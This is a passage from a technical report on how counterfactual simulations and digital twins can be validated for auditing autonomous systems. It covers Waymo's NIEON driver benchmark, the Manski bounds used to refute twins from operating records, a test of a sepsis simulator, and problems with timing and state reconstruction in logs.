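Police had reported that many of the drivers in the Chandler crashes were impaired, so doing better than them is a weak test. Waymo (2022) introduced a stricter benchmark called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), which models a sober driver who is always watching the danger. No one drives like this all the time, because everyone sometimes checks a mirror or reaches for something.

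The first part of the model is the response time, which varies because people respond faster to a sudden danger than to one that develops gradually. It is also hard to say when to start timing. If the car in front brakes for a red light, the driver behind was expecting it and has nothing to respond to. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes the solution, which is to start timing at the first surprising evidence that the driver needs to act, such as a car braking on an open road with nothing ahead of it.

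The model also needs to know how quickly the danger becomes clear. The time from the first surprising sign to the point where the driver can be sure is the *ramp-up time*. For rear-end conflicts, Waymo's researchers studied 36 real crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was unimpaired and watching the road. They marked the key moments by hand and fitted a straight line:

response time = 0.63 seconds + 0.47 × ramp-up time

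NIEON, the modelled driver, responds after 0.63 seconds if the danger is obvious at once, and 1.57 seconds after the first sign if the danger takes two seconds to become clear. Real drivers' response times varied widely around the fitted line that gives these times (the correlation was 0.55), but NIEON always uses the value on the line. Waymo built similar models for other kinds of conflict from further driving data.

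The second part is the evasive action. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues modelled braking that reaches its maximum of 8.3 metres per second squared in a little under 0.3 seconds, based on what people did in real crashes and near-crashes. For each conflict, they simulated braking in a straight line, while swerving left, and while swerving right. They ruled out any swerve that left the road or hit a fixed object.

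NIEON, a model of an attentive driver, is scored on whichever response turns out best. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) note in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that a person would have to pick a direction without knowing the result. In this respect, NIEON is harder to beat than a real attentive driver.

The researchers compared NIEON with Waymo's software in the 16 Chandler conflicts where the software, as responder, had needed an emergency manoeuvre. The software prevented 12 of the 16 collisions and reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. The software did better mainly because it responded earlier. NIEON hadn't begun to brake or swerve before impact in three of its six collisions.

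A difference of two collisions in 16 is small, and the comparison tests only emergency reactions. NIEON takes over from Waymo's software when the conflict begins, starting with the car's current speed and position, so the comparison doesn't test whether a careful person would have approached more slowly. In one case, the original driver had been going just under the speed limit, but NIEON started at the limit, and its collision carried a slightly higher injury risk than the real one.

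Waymo built the driver model used as the benchmark, as well as the software and the simulator. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) found that the estimated chance of a skilled, attentive driver preventing a collision depends strongly on the driver model used. A finding that "an attentive human couldn't have avoided this" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the model and its settings. Outsiders can use models other than Waymo's. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), for example, comes with public code and simulation data.

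### Choosing the scenarios and deciding what counts as a pass

Waymo uses NIEON in a testing programme that its software has to pass before driverless service starts in a new area. Kusano and colleagues describe how the programme worked for San Francisco and central Phoenix. Every scenario begins with another road user doing something surprising, and the software has to respond.

To find scenarios, engineers list combinations of road users, road layouts and manoeuvres, and drop those that couldn't produce a conflict. They check the list against crash databases and videos of real crashes, and then against what Waymo's test cars encounter. In San Francisco, for example, the cars met groups of more than 20 pedestrians about 50 times as often as in suburban Chandler. Waymo therefore added scenarios in which a pedestrian suddenly breaks away from a crowd. It also added one in which a person jumps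 out of the back of a double-parked truck.

Most scenarios start as recordings from a closed test track, which gives the simulation real sensor data. Test drivers perform a manoeuvre at a safe distance, or a mannequin stands in for a pedestrian. Engineers can then change the positions and speeds in the recording until the situation would be dangerous. For scenarios that are too risky or impractical to record, such as those with high speeds or light rail, engineers simulate the sensor data too.

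A scenario is useful only if it can separate good driving from bad. If NIEON always avoids the collision, or never can, Waymo's software will probably get the same result, and the comparison won't show which drives better. The researchers therefore run NIEON with several response times and test statistically whether its failure rate changes. If the rate doesn't change within a group of scenarios, they add more scenarios to that group. They base this decision only on NIEON's results, which makes it harder to fill the test with scenarios that suit Waymo's software.

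The software doesn't have to beat NIEON in every scenario. Waymo sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by the type of conflict and the other road user, and also into two broad groups, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. In each group, the software must do at least as well as NIEON on two counts:

- *Collisions*. This count leaves out impacts to the rear of the car and those that happen while it is stationary, because NIEON would fare the same in them.
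- *Serious injury events*. These are collisions where the estimated probability of a serious injury passes a threshold, which is 5% for collisions between vehicles, 1.5% for child pedestrians, and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

The grouping prevents good results with cars from hiding bad results with cyclists. Waymo can also make the benchmark stricter by lowering the constant in the response-time formula (0.63 seconds for rear-end conflicts), which makes NIEON respond sooner. Because pedestrians and cyclists are more likely to be severely injured, Waymo uses a lower constant for them than for vehicles. Waymo chooses these settings, which determine how hard the benchmark is for its own system to meet.

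The evaluation contained more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist, and the software passed. Kusano and colleagues don't give collision counts for the software or NIEON, so a reader can't tell by how much the software passed.

They do report some checks on the simulator. Repeating the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software changed the scores very little. Before each launch, Waymo also runs about 70 of the scenarios on a test track, using soft mannequins that the car can hit safely. The simulation must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests, so that any error is cautious. This checks the simulator against physical reality, which the Chandler study did not do, but it covers only collisions with soft targets.

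The researchers also used takeovers to check the scenario library. They reviewed 419 simulated events in which the software had to respond to another road user after a safety driver had taken over. The library already covered 313 of them, and Waymo added scenarios for the other 106. Kusano and colleagues take this as a sign that the library covers most of what happens on the road. It also means that the library had been missing a quarter of these conflicts, many of them involving vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways. This is a good argument for simulating takeovers, since the safety drivers had prevented these events and the gap wouldn't have been visible in the actual outcomes.

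One comparison between software versions exposed a weakness in the benchmark. In a group of pedestrian-crossing scenarios, the new version had more simulated collisions than the old one. Engineers found that it braked earlier and harder, where the old version had passed close to the pedestrian. The result relative to NIEON hardly changed, because NIEON starts from the software's approach to the conflict, so its results shifted too. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no changes. That may have been right, but the same effect could hide a real decline. If a new version approached pedestrians too fast, NIEON would also start from that speed, and the software might still pass.

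The programme also doesn't predict how bystanders would react. If the software steers the vehicle into the next lane to avoid a pedestrian, the test doesn't estimate whether a car in that lane would hit the vehicle. That would require a model of how likely other drivers are to make each possible response.

### What has changed since 2025

Waymo's cars have now driven far enough for researchers to measure many kinds of crash directly. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities. Quartz (2026) reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over more than 220 million miles. *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* (Harvey, 2025) reports 96% fewer intersection crashes over 56 million miles. Safety drivers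 had often prevented crashes of this type in 2019.

These figures weaken the argument that serious harm is too rare to measure, but 220 million miles is still only about 2% of the 10 billion that Scanlon and colleagues cite for fatal collisions alone. A new software version also has no mileage of its own before its release, and a crash rate can't show whether a car could have avoided a particular collision. The human average in the IIHS comparison also includes drivers who are distracted, tired or impaired, as TechSpot points out, whereas NIEON represents a driver who is none of these.

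Other researchers have also studied simulated alternatives, often with similar assumptions. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) builds tests from real crashes and, like the Chandler study, keeps the other vehicle on a fixed path. It treats near-crashes, where the car only just avoids a collision, as the limit of what the software can handle. *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) uses crash reports instead of a full simulation. Its procedure generates physically possible alternatives to an action and evaluates each one using similar past cases. This requires much less information about the scene, but it provides weaker evidence about a particular car than simulating that car would.

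*XMind* (2026) describes work by Nishiyama and colleagues that uses counterfactual simulation to separate a driving system's avoidable failures from its unavoidable ones. XMind itself stores the results of evaluating several possible actions, so that a driving system can use them to choose an action when it meets a similar risk. Simulated alternatives therefore help the system make decisions as well as helping people judge them afterward.

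The biggest technical change in the simulators is that some researchers now use *world models*, which are trained to generate video of what would happen after a given action. To check such predictions, *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* uses CARLA, a conventional driving simulator that can run the same world again. One run records the original action and an event, such as another car pulling out. A second run changes only the action, which shows the true outcome of the alternative action, something a real log never contains. A third keeps the new action but leaves out the event, for comparison. The other road users follow fixed scripts, so the benchmark can't test whether a world model predicts their reactions correctly.

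*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests world models on real accidents. The model receives the opening of an accident scene, and people check whether the generated video contains the collision. They also check ordinary scenes for collisions that shouldn't be there. When a model misses a collision that was half a second away, the researchers record how it failed. The other road user may change course or fade from view, the car may leave the path it was told to follow, or the whole scene may freeze. Any of these failures would ruin an audit. For example, if the other car vanishes from the simulation, almost any alternative action will appear to have prevented the crash.

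## The case that operating records can refute a twin but not certify it

A simulated alternative is only as reliable as the twin that produced it. A twin can reproduce what happened in thousands of past cases and still be wrong about what would have happened after a different action. Cornish and colleagues, who first posted their argument in 2023 and published the current version in 2026, show why comparing the twin with operating records can't rule this out, however many records there are.

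### What the records leave open

Cornish and colleagues call a twin *interventionally correct* if it meets the following condition for every starting observation x₀ and every sequence of actions a:

X̂(x₀, a) has the same distribution as X(a) given X₀ = x₀

Here X(a) is what would follow those actions in the real system, and X̂(x₀, a) is what the twin simulates. The condition concerns distributions, not individual cases. If 90% of a certain kind of order would arrive on time after approval, then about 900 of every 1,000 simulated orders should arrive on time. The twin doesn't have to match which orders those are, so even a correct twin may not show what would have happened in a particular episode. It is still good enough for planning because it gives the right odds for every course of action.

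The hard part is "every sequence of actions", because a record contains only the outcome of the action that someone took. Suppose a purchasing agent approved 70% of many requests for urgent parts and refused the other 30%, and 90% of the approved orders arrived on time. An auditor asks what share would have arrived on time if the agent had approved every request.

The refused orders might have done as well as the others, or every one of them might have been late. The log would be the same either way, because the two possibilities differ only where nobody placed an order. A twin that is correct in one case is wrong in the other, and more records would only make the 70% and 90% estimates more precise.

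Cornish and colleagues' proof generalises this example. They take any real process, leave every recorded outcome alone, and change only what would have happened if people had taken certain actions in cases where they didn't. The new process generates the same data but responds differently to those actions. This works whenever the records include at least some such cases, which they almost always do. Statisticians have long known the result as the *fundamental problem of causal inference*, but Cornish and colleagues think it is less familiar to people who build digital twins.

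### How a hidden factor makes a bad twin look good

The refused orders often differed from the approved ones, because whoever made the decision had a reason for it. If that reason also affected the outcome and isn't in the data, the data have *unmeasured confounding*.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) gives a hypothetical clinical example. A drug causes weight gain in patients who have a certain enzyme and has no effect on those who lack it. Doctors use lab reports to prescribe the drug only to patients with the enzyme, but the dataset omits those reports, so the drug appears to cause weight gain in patients in general.

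A twin that predicts weight gain for everyone would match these records perfectly but be wrong about every patient without the enzyme. A better twin, which predicts that only some patients would gain weight, would match the records less well, so choosing the twin with the closest fit would mean choosing the wrong one.

Cornish and colleagues describe the same problem in a fleet of cars. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but makes one with old pads skid. The drivers know roughly how old their pads are, so those with old pads avoid braking hard. Because the data don't include the age of the pads, hard braking looks effective for the whole fleet. An investigator who relied on a twin fitted to these data might blame a driver for not braking harder when braking harder would have caused a skid.

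Recording the age of the pads would solve this problem. But the weather could have the same effect, and so could other things nobody thought to record.

### What the records do establish

Records still limit what could be true. The econometrician Charles Manski showed in 1990 how to work out these limits without assuming anything about hidden factors. In the purchasing example, each order scores 1 if it arrives on time and 0 if it doesn't. The average if the agent had approved everything has two parts:

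average = (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × m) = 0.63 + 0.3m

The log supplies every number except m, the average the refused orders would have had. Since m is between 0 and 1, the true average must be between 0.63 and 0.93.

A twin that predicts 0.55 is therefore wrong, because the average would have been at least 0.63 even if every refused order had been late. This holds whatever the agent's reasons for refusing.

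A twin that predicts 0.80 passes the test, but that doesn't confirm it. The prediction is right only if about 57% of the refused orders would have arrived on time, and the log contains no evidence about that. If the real figure were 10%, the true average would be 0.66. A twin that predicts 0.90 matches the average in the log exactly, but it is right only if the refused orders would have arrived on time as often as the approved ones.

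The width of the band, as a share of the possible range, equals the share of cases in which the action wasn't taken, here 30%. This seriously limits the test's use in auditing, because after an incident people often want to know about an action that the system rarely took. If an agent took some action in only 2% of cases, the band for that action covers 98% of the possible range, and almost any twin will pass.

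### Extending the bounds to sequences of actions

The band is even wider for sequences of decisions, because any particular sequence is rarer than any of its steps. If a doctor chooses one of 25 treatments every hour for four hours, there are 390,625 possible sequences.

Cornish and colleagues reduce this problem by looking at groups of patients for whom a given sequence is common. Giving fluids two hours in a row may be unusual overall but normal for patients whose blood pressure stays low after the first hour. But whether a patient belongs to this group depends on how they respond to the first dose, and the records don't show that response for patients who never received it.

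Their solution is to check each patient against the definition of the group only for as long as the patient's treatment follows the sequence. Take 100 patients who arrive with low blood pressure, and the sequence "fluids, then fluids again":

- Twenty don't get fluids in the first hour. They stay in the calculation, because they met the definition up to the point where their treatment departed from the sequence.
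- Eighty get fluids. Thirty of them recover, so they no longer meet the definition and drop out.
- The other 50 still have low blood pressure, and 45 of them get fluids again.

This leaves 70 patients, of whom 45 received the full sequence. The calculation uses the recorded outcomes of those 45. For the other 25, it assumes the lowest possible outcome to get the lower bound and the highest to get the upper bound. The band covers 25/70 of the possible range, or about 36%. Suppose three of the patients who recovered also got fluids twice. Manski's original method, applied to all 100 patients, would then have 48 complete sequences and a band covering 52% of the range.

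Some of the 20 patients who didn't get fluids would have recovered with them, so they don't belong in the group. Including them is safe because they count at the worst possible value, which can only widen the band. Cornish and colleagues also prove that nobody can narrow these bounds without more assumptions.

### Testing a simulator of sepsis patients

Cornish and colleagues tried the method on the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body used for medical training and research. They compared it with 11,677 four-hour trajectories of adults with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from the MIMIC-III database of intensive care patients. The actions were the hourly doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

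The researchers used 583 of the trajectories to choose what to test and kept the other 11,094 for the tests. They tested 721 combinations of a physiological quantity (such as blood sodium), an hour, a sequence of doses and a group of patients. They defined the groups by sex, age and whether the quantity had been above or below its median at each hour. For each combination, they tested whether the simulated average was too low and whether it was too high, which made 1,442 hypotheses.

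Calculating the bounds requires a lowest and highest possible value, but blood sodium has no useful limits of this kind, so the researchers cut off values outside a range based on the 20th and 80th percentiles in the 583 trajectories. They did the same to the simulated values. They ran Pulse 26,115 times, starting each run from a real patient's data and giving the doses in question. They rejected a hypothesis only if the gap was too large to attribute to chance, keeping the risk of any false rejection across all the tests to at most 5%.

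They rejected 85 of the 1,442 hypotheses. Their text reports rejections for ten physiological quantities, though their detailed results list nine:

| Quantity | Rejected | Tested | Simulation starts from the patient's own value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood chloride | 24 | 94 | No |
| Blood sodium | 21 | 94 | No |
| Blood potassium | 13 | 94 | No |
| Skin temperature | 10 | 86 | No |
| Blood calcium | 5 | 88 | No |
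| Blood glucose | 5 | 96 | No |
| Carbon dioxide pressure in arteries | 3 | 70 | No |
| Blood bicarbonate | 2 | 90 | No |
| Systolic blood pressure | 2 | 154 | Yes |
| Heart rate | 0 | 162 | Yes |
| Breathing rate | 0 | 172 | Yes |

Pulse consistently gave values that were too low for chloride and skin temperature, and too high for sodium and glucose. Developers can use this to improve the simulator, and doctors can give less weight to those outputs in the meantime. The researchers rejected 281 hypotheses with a less cautious statistical method, but only 22 of 690 with Manski's original bounds.

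The last column of the table affects how to interpret the errors. The version of Pulse in the study let users set only seven patient characteristics: age, sex, weight, heart rate, breathing rate and two measures of blood pressure. Everything else started at a default value, and 83 of the 85 rejections concern these other quantities. These rejections are still failures, because a correct twin would, for example, give the right range of sodium levels for patients with those seven characteristics. But the fault may lie in the starting values rather than in how Pulse models the treatment, and the test can't distinguish the two.

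The absence of rejections for heart rate does not show that Pulse simulates it well, because the bounds may have been too wide to expose errors.

### Why the closer match failed

The study also shows that comparing a twin's output directly with the data can mislead. Cornish and colleagues plotted Pulse's average bicarbonate level against the recorded average for two combinations of treatment and patient group. The test refuted Pulse at the first hour for the combination where the two lines were fairly close, but not at any hour for the one where they were further apart. For glucose, two comparisons looked almost identical, but only one led to a rejection.

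This happens because the test doesn't measure the distance between the twin and the recorded average. It checks whether the twin falls outside the range that the records allow, and that range depends on how often doctors gave the treatment. Suppose outcomes run from 0 to 1 and the recorded average is 0.50 in two groups of patients:

- In one group, 95% of patients got the treatment. The true average must be between 0.475 and 0.525, so a twin that predicts 0.55 is wrong.
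- In the other, 40% got it. The true average could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.80, so a twin that predicts 0.70 might be right.

An auditor who judged by closeness alone would trust the twin in the first group and distrust it in the second.

The method assumes that the trajectories are independent examples of the same process. This is reasonable for patients but less so for purchases, since approving one order can use up the budget for another. The method also assumes that the process hasn't changed since someone collected the data.

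### Randomised trials

Cornish and colleagues accept that stronger conclusions are possible when there is good reason to rule out hidden factors. A randomised trial is the clearest case. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, the enzyme can't influence the choice, so the patients who got the drug show what would have happened to the others, on average, if they had got it too.

Trials can therefore expose flaws in twins that fit ordinary data well. In *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, Koyun (2026) assembled 9,996 comparisons between treatment and control groups from 7,207 registered trials. Nearly all the trials used for the main test were randomised. Koyun trained a simulator on the earlier trials and had it predict the effects in later ones. The simulator appeared modestly successful on yes-or-no outcomes, removing 21% of the error that comes from always guessing the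 average effect.

Koyun then trained a copy of the simulator without information about the treatment. The copy did better, removing about 30% of the error. The simulator had apparently learned what results to expect for a given disease and type of trial, but nothing useful about the drugs.

Claude Sonnet 5, a language model that read only the trial protocols, made some use of the information about the treatment. Its error was 20% lower when the protocol included the treatment. When Koyun swapped the treatment and control groups in the description, the predicted effect changed direction in 86% of cases. Including the treatment may help more than the 20% suggests, since a model can often infer the type of drug from the rest of the protocol. But Koyun couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the trial results in training.

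Digital twins of survey participants have had similar problems. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a detailed profile of each person and used it to simulate how they would respond to opt-in and opt-out choices about organ donation and green energy. Its estimates of the effect were substantially biased compared with the results of the real randomised experiments, which had 600 participants each.

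Drug developers use twins in a way that avoids this problem. In a method called PROCOVA, a model predicts how each patient in a trial would do without the new drug, and statisticians use the predictions to adjust the trial's results. As Koyun explains, the adjustment is unbiased because the model makes its predictions without information about the treatment. The evidence about the drug comes from the trial, so nobody has to trust the twin to show whether the drug works.

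A trial supports a twin only for the actions and kinds of people it included, and trials can be slow, expensive or unethical. It would be unethical, for example, to make randomly chosen cars brake late in front of pedestrians, but a company could let its purchasing agent choose at random between two suppliers when the rules allow either.

### Known physics

Cornish and colleagues prove that hidden factors also cause no confounding if the recorded state and the action completely determine what happens next, because hidden factors then cannot change the outcome of a given action in a given state. They think this assumption may be reasonable in some low-level physics and engineering.

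The laws of motion determine a car's stopping distance only if the friction is known, and friction depends on the brake pads. If the log leaves out the pads' condition, two cars with identical records can stop at different distances. An engineer who relies on physics therefore has to show that the record includes every input to the equations. Few people could show that for a hospital patient, let alone for a supplier deciding whom to serve first.

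### Can a software log rule out hidden factors?

Unmeasured confounding seems easier to avoid with autonomous systems than with doctors. Data are free of it if whoever chose each action relied only on recorded information and on randomness unrelated to the outcome. A doctor may notice that a patient looks unwell and never write it down, whereas a program has only its inputs, and its operator can log all of them.

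For a purchasing agent, this means keeping the full text of everything that reached the model. If the operator keeps only a summary, the missing details can act like the missing laboratory report. But the log doesn't have to allow an exact re-run. The rounding differences that stop a language model from producing the same output twice do no more harm than a coin toss, as long as they are unrelated to the supplier.

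The advantage disappears when people can intervene. The manager who confirms PR-2048 may have learned something from a phone call to the supplier, and a safety driver may take over because a pedestrian looks distracted. Even a complete log of the software's inputs may omit what the person knew when choosing the final action.

Even a complete log of a fully automated system may not contain the evidence an auditor needs. Taufiq points out that estimating the results of a new decision policy requires the old policy to have sometimes taken the same actions in the same circumstances. Software often follows fixed rules. If an agent always refuses orders from high-risk suppliers, no hidden factors affect its decisions, but the log also has no record of what happens when it approves such an order. An agent that varies its choices is harder to replay exactly, but its log contains better evidence about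 the alternatives.

When the old policy did sometimes take the action, the standard method gives each recorded case a weight:

weight = probability of the action under the new policy ÷ probability under the old policy

If the old agent approved 10% of orders of a certain kind and the new one would approve 90%, each recorded approval counts nine times. A few unusual cases can then dominate the estimate. Taufiq notes that this gets worse with more possible actions and more information behind each decision. The problem would be severe for agents that read long documents, because hardly any two cases are alike.

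A well-kept software log can therefore support more conclusions than a hospital database can, mainly about routine decisions that the system makes automatically and with some variation. But the log shows only how the agent made its choice, not how suppliers or other drivers would have reacted to a different one.

Auditors can assume that the influence of hidden factors is limited even when they can't rule those factors out, an approach called *sensitivity analysis*. In the purchasing example, suppose an auditor assumes that at least half of the refused orders would have arrived on time. The lower bound then rises from 0.63 to 0.78, and a twin that predicts 0.70 fails. The data can't show whether the assumption is true, so the auditor has to state and defend it.

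### A rival approach to validation

Laudy (2026), in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, is more willing to build up trust in a twin. The framework has five levels of tests:

- *Level 0* compares the overall distribution of simulated outcomes with the real one, separately for people who got the treatment and people who didn't.
- *Level 1* repeats the comparison within groups of similar people.
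- *Level 2* compares the prediction for each person with what happened to that person.
- *Level 3* compares the simulated effect of the treatment with the result of a randomised trial or a credible substitute.
- *Level 4* tests how far the results depend on assumptions that no data can check.

The idea is that a twin that is accurate about the treatment people received deserves some trust about the treatment they didn't. Laudy acknowledges that this requires an assumption, called *transportability across arms*, which allows the twin's error to grow by up to a penalty, δ, when it predicts outcomes under the unobserved treatment. Nobody can measure δ directly. If the measured error at Level 1 is 0.05 for both treatments and outcomes run from 0 to 1, the error in the average effect is at most 0.10 plus the penalties.

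In Taufiq's enzyme example, the twin that predicts weight gain for everyone who takes the drug would pass Levels 0 to 2, because everyone who took it did gain weight. It would fail at Level 3, since a randomised trial would include people without the enzyme. Laudy treats this pattern as a sign that transportability has failed. Where no trial exists, however, passing the lower levels does not protect against the error that Cornish and colleagues warn about.

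Even a trial can't answer some questions. Laudy describes two simulators that agree on the average benefit of a treatment and pass Levels 0 to 3 equally well. One predicts that 87% of people benefit and the other predicts 61%. No data can show which is right, because nobody experiences both treatments at once. Laudy also says no simulator based on a language model has yet passed the full set of tests for a specific causal question.

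Farzi, Kipps and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins*, draw on both approaches. They judge each claim made with a twin separately, as pass, fail or indeterminate. Matching the observed outcomes is necessary for a pass but never sufficient. Surviving an attempt at refutation shows only that someone tested the claim. One failed mandatory check fails the claim, however well the twin does elsewhere, and an unresolved one makes it indeterminate.

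They also check whether apparently separate pieces of evidence share a source. If developers tuned a simulator on the same patients they later use to evaluate it, agreement between its predictions and those patients' data isn't independent confirmation. A pass means only that the available evidence supports the claim under the stated assumptions. Under these rules, the purchasing twin that predicted 0.55 would fail. The one that predicted 0.80 would be indeterminate until someone had evidence about the orders the agent refused.

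## Does the replay start from the state the system faced?

Even with a perfect model, a replay can give the wrong answer if it starts from the wrong state. The default starting values in the Pulse study may have caused such errors, and an auditor who relies on a log can have the same problem.

### Four ways to get the starting state wrong

The log may omit part of the state, such as the tool timeouts missing from DNative-Twin's graph. In air traffic control, some of the state is unknown even to the controller. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, is developing a digital twin of the UK's upper airspace for training and testing AI controllers. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, note that air traffic controllers usually don't know an aircraft's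 mass or how quickly its pilots will respond. An auditor can re-run a controller's decision without this information, because the controller didn't have it either. But the auditor can't say exactly where the aircraft would have gone after a different instruction, since a heavy aircraft climbs more slowly than a light one.

A record can also be accurate but arrive late. Suppose someone issued an alert about supplier S-17 at 9:00, the purchasing agent recommended approving PR-2048 at 11:00, and the alert reached the agent at 14:00. An auditor who reads the log that evening will find an alert dated two hours before the recommendation, and may wrongly conclude that the agent ignored it.

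The systems' clocks may also disagree. Suppose the manager's authority to approve orders expires at 17:00. The purchasing system records the approval at 16:59, but the staff permissions system's clock is three minutes ahead, so by that clock the approval came two minutes too late. Disagreeing clocks can also put events in the wrong order. If a car's camera clock runs 0.3 seconds ahead of its brake clock, and the car brakes 0.2 seconds after detecting a pedestrian, the log will show it braking before the detection.

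Finally, a replay can include data corrected after the event, so that the auditor judges the system on facts it didn't have. Bluebird's historical replays use wind data that meteorologists processed afterward, while live operation must use forecasts. The processed data are better for learning how aircraft fly, but if an auditor used them to judge a controller, a sensible instruction based on a poor forecast could look careless. Keane and colleagues say the effect of this difference still needs to be assessed.

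Data cleaning can cause the same problem. Bluebird's source data sometimes record the instruction "descend when ready" as "descend now", so the researchers correct the label by using radar to see how long the pilot waited. This probably brings the record closer to what the controller said. But if software had received the wrong label at the time, a faithful replay would have to give it the wrong label again.

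### Two times for every record

To prevent these mix-ups, each record needs both the time an event happened and the time the system learned of it. DNative-Twin stores both, and Pang and colleagues call them the *source time* and the *ingestion time*. Suppose that the alert about S-17 later turns out to be a typing error for another supplier, S-71:

| Record | Time it describes | Time the agent received it |
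|---|---|---|
| Supplier file with no warnings | 16:00 the day before | 16:05 the day before |
| Alert about S-17 | 9:00 | 14:00 |
| Correction: the alert was about S-71 | 9:00 | 18:00 |

To reconstruct what the agent knew at 11:00, the auditor uses only what the agent had received by then, which is the file with no warnings. If the agent refused a different order from S-17 at 15:00, the auditor has to include the warning but not the correction. The warning was wrong, but the refusal was reasonable given the information available. A replay that used the corrected file would make the refusal look baseless.

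To simulate what would have happened if the agent had approved that order, the auditor needs the correction, because the supplier was sound. The same audit therefore needs one version of the state for judging the decision and another for estimating its consequences. If the log stored only event times, the alert would wrongly appear in the replay of the 11:00 decision, and if it stored only receipt times, the auditor couldn't tell which moment a correction applied to.

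The operator also has to add corrections as new records instead of overwriting the old ones, or nobody can recover what the agent saw. The time of receipt should be when the information reached the agent itself. If the agent was working from yesterday's copy of the company's database, it could not have used an alert that entered the database at 9:05. In that case the two times also show a five-hour delay, which may be a fault in how the operator runs the system.

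### When a timing error reverses the finding

A timing error of 0.2 seconds misplaces a car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) by 6 metres. Whether this matters depends on how narrow the margin was in the case being replayed.

Suppose a stationary truck came into view when the car was 75 metres away, according to the log. The car's software takes half a second to respond, during which the car travels 15 metres. Braking at 8 metres per second squared then takes another 56.25 metres:

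stopping distance = 15 + 30² ÷ (2 × 8) = 71.25 metres

The auditor concludes that the car could have stopped with 3.75 metres to spare. But if the clocks were wrong by 0.2 seconds and the truck was really 69 metres away, the car would have hit it at about 6 metres per second, even with perfect braking. The finding reverses once the timing error exceeds 0.125 seconds. If the truck had come into view at 120 metres, the same error would not change the finding.

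Aircraft move faster, and the Bluebird twin receives their positions only about every six seconds. An aircraft at 230 metres per second travels about 1.4 kilometres in that time. Controllers must normally keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles (9.3 kilometres) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. An error of 1.4 kilometres could therefore change the verdict on two aircraft that passed 9 kilometres apart at the same height, but not if they passed 15 kilometres apart.

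An error that large would occur only if the replay left the aircraft at its last recorded position until the next update. A replay can instead draw a straight line between the two positions. For an aircraft turning steadily at a bank angle of 25 degrees, the line would be wrong by about 20 metres at most. But it uses a position that hadn't arrived when the decision was made, so it introduces a little hindsight. A controller could only project the aircraft forward from the last update. If the aircraft began this turn just after that update, the projection would be wrong by about 80 metres six seconds later. That is still small compared with 9.3 kilometres, so six-second updates are good enough for most questions about separation. They are less suitable for establishing whether an instruction came just before or just after a pilot began to turn.

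### Estimating the state from noisy data

A twin usually starts from an estimate of the state, because sensors are never perfectly accurate and some parts of the state have no sensor. The standard approach is to predict the state from the previous estimate and then correct the prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. The Kalman filter is the best-known example.

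Suppose a twin predicts that a car is 100 metres from a junction, with a typical error of 2 metres, and a sensor puts it at 103 metres, with a typical error of 1 metre. The weight on the sensor depends on the squares of these errors:

weight = 2² ÷ (2² + 1²) = 0.8

The new estimate is 100 + 0.8 × 3 = 102.4 metres, and its typical error falls to about 0.9 metres. This is more accurate than either source alone if their errors are independent. If both sources relied on the same faulty map, the estimate would look more certain than it was.

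After the event, engineers can improve the estimate of where the car was by also using later measurements, a method called *smoothing*. But an auditor who wants to know what the software could have worked out at the time should use the unsmoothed estimate.

Predictions also fill the gaps between measurements. *A Network Digital Twin of a 5G Private Network* (2025) describes using a predictive model to keep the twin's state current until the next data arrive. A log of that twin's state would mix measured and predicted values, so it should label each value as one or the other. Otherwise, an auditor might treat a prediction as evidence of what happened.

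### Why twins don't synchronise constantly

More frequent updates would reduce these errors, but they cost money and use computing time. If the twin represents a communications network, the updates can also congest that network. Tan and Matta (2023), in *The digital twin synchronization problem*, worked out when an update is worth making.

They give three reasons why a twin drifts from its target. Random events, such as breakdowns, send the real system along a different path from the simulated one. The real system also changes as equipment wears out or engineers modify it, and the model may have been wrong in the first place. Copying the current state into the twin corrects the drift from random events, but the other two problems require changes to the model.

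Tan and Matta's main example is a machine that makes one part per cycle while it works. In each cycle, a working machine has a 1% chance of breaking down and a broken one has a 9% chance of being repaired, so it works 90% of the time in the long run. The twin predicts how many parts the machine will make in the next ten cycles. By their formula, the right prediction is about 9.7 if the machine is working now and 3.1 if it is broken. A twin that hasn't had an update for a long time would predict 9.0, which is nearly right for a working machine but far too high for a broken one.

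The best policy is therefore to synchronise mostly when the machine is down. When the synchronisation cost was low, a fixed schedule updated the twin in all six periods, while the condition-based policy updated it 2.4 times on average. Across the synchronisation costs tested, the total cost of the condition-based policy was at most 12% higher than with perfect foresight.

This makes sense for planning production, but it can leave an auditor with poor records. The policy minimises the average cost of bad forecasts, so it skips updates when everything looks normal, which is often when accidents begin. It also assumes that someone can observe the machine's condition reliably before deciding whether to synchronise. Tan and Matta leave systems with hidden conditions to later research.

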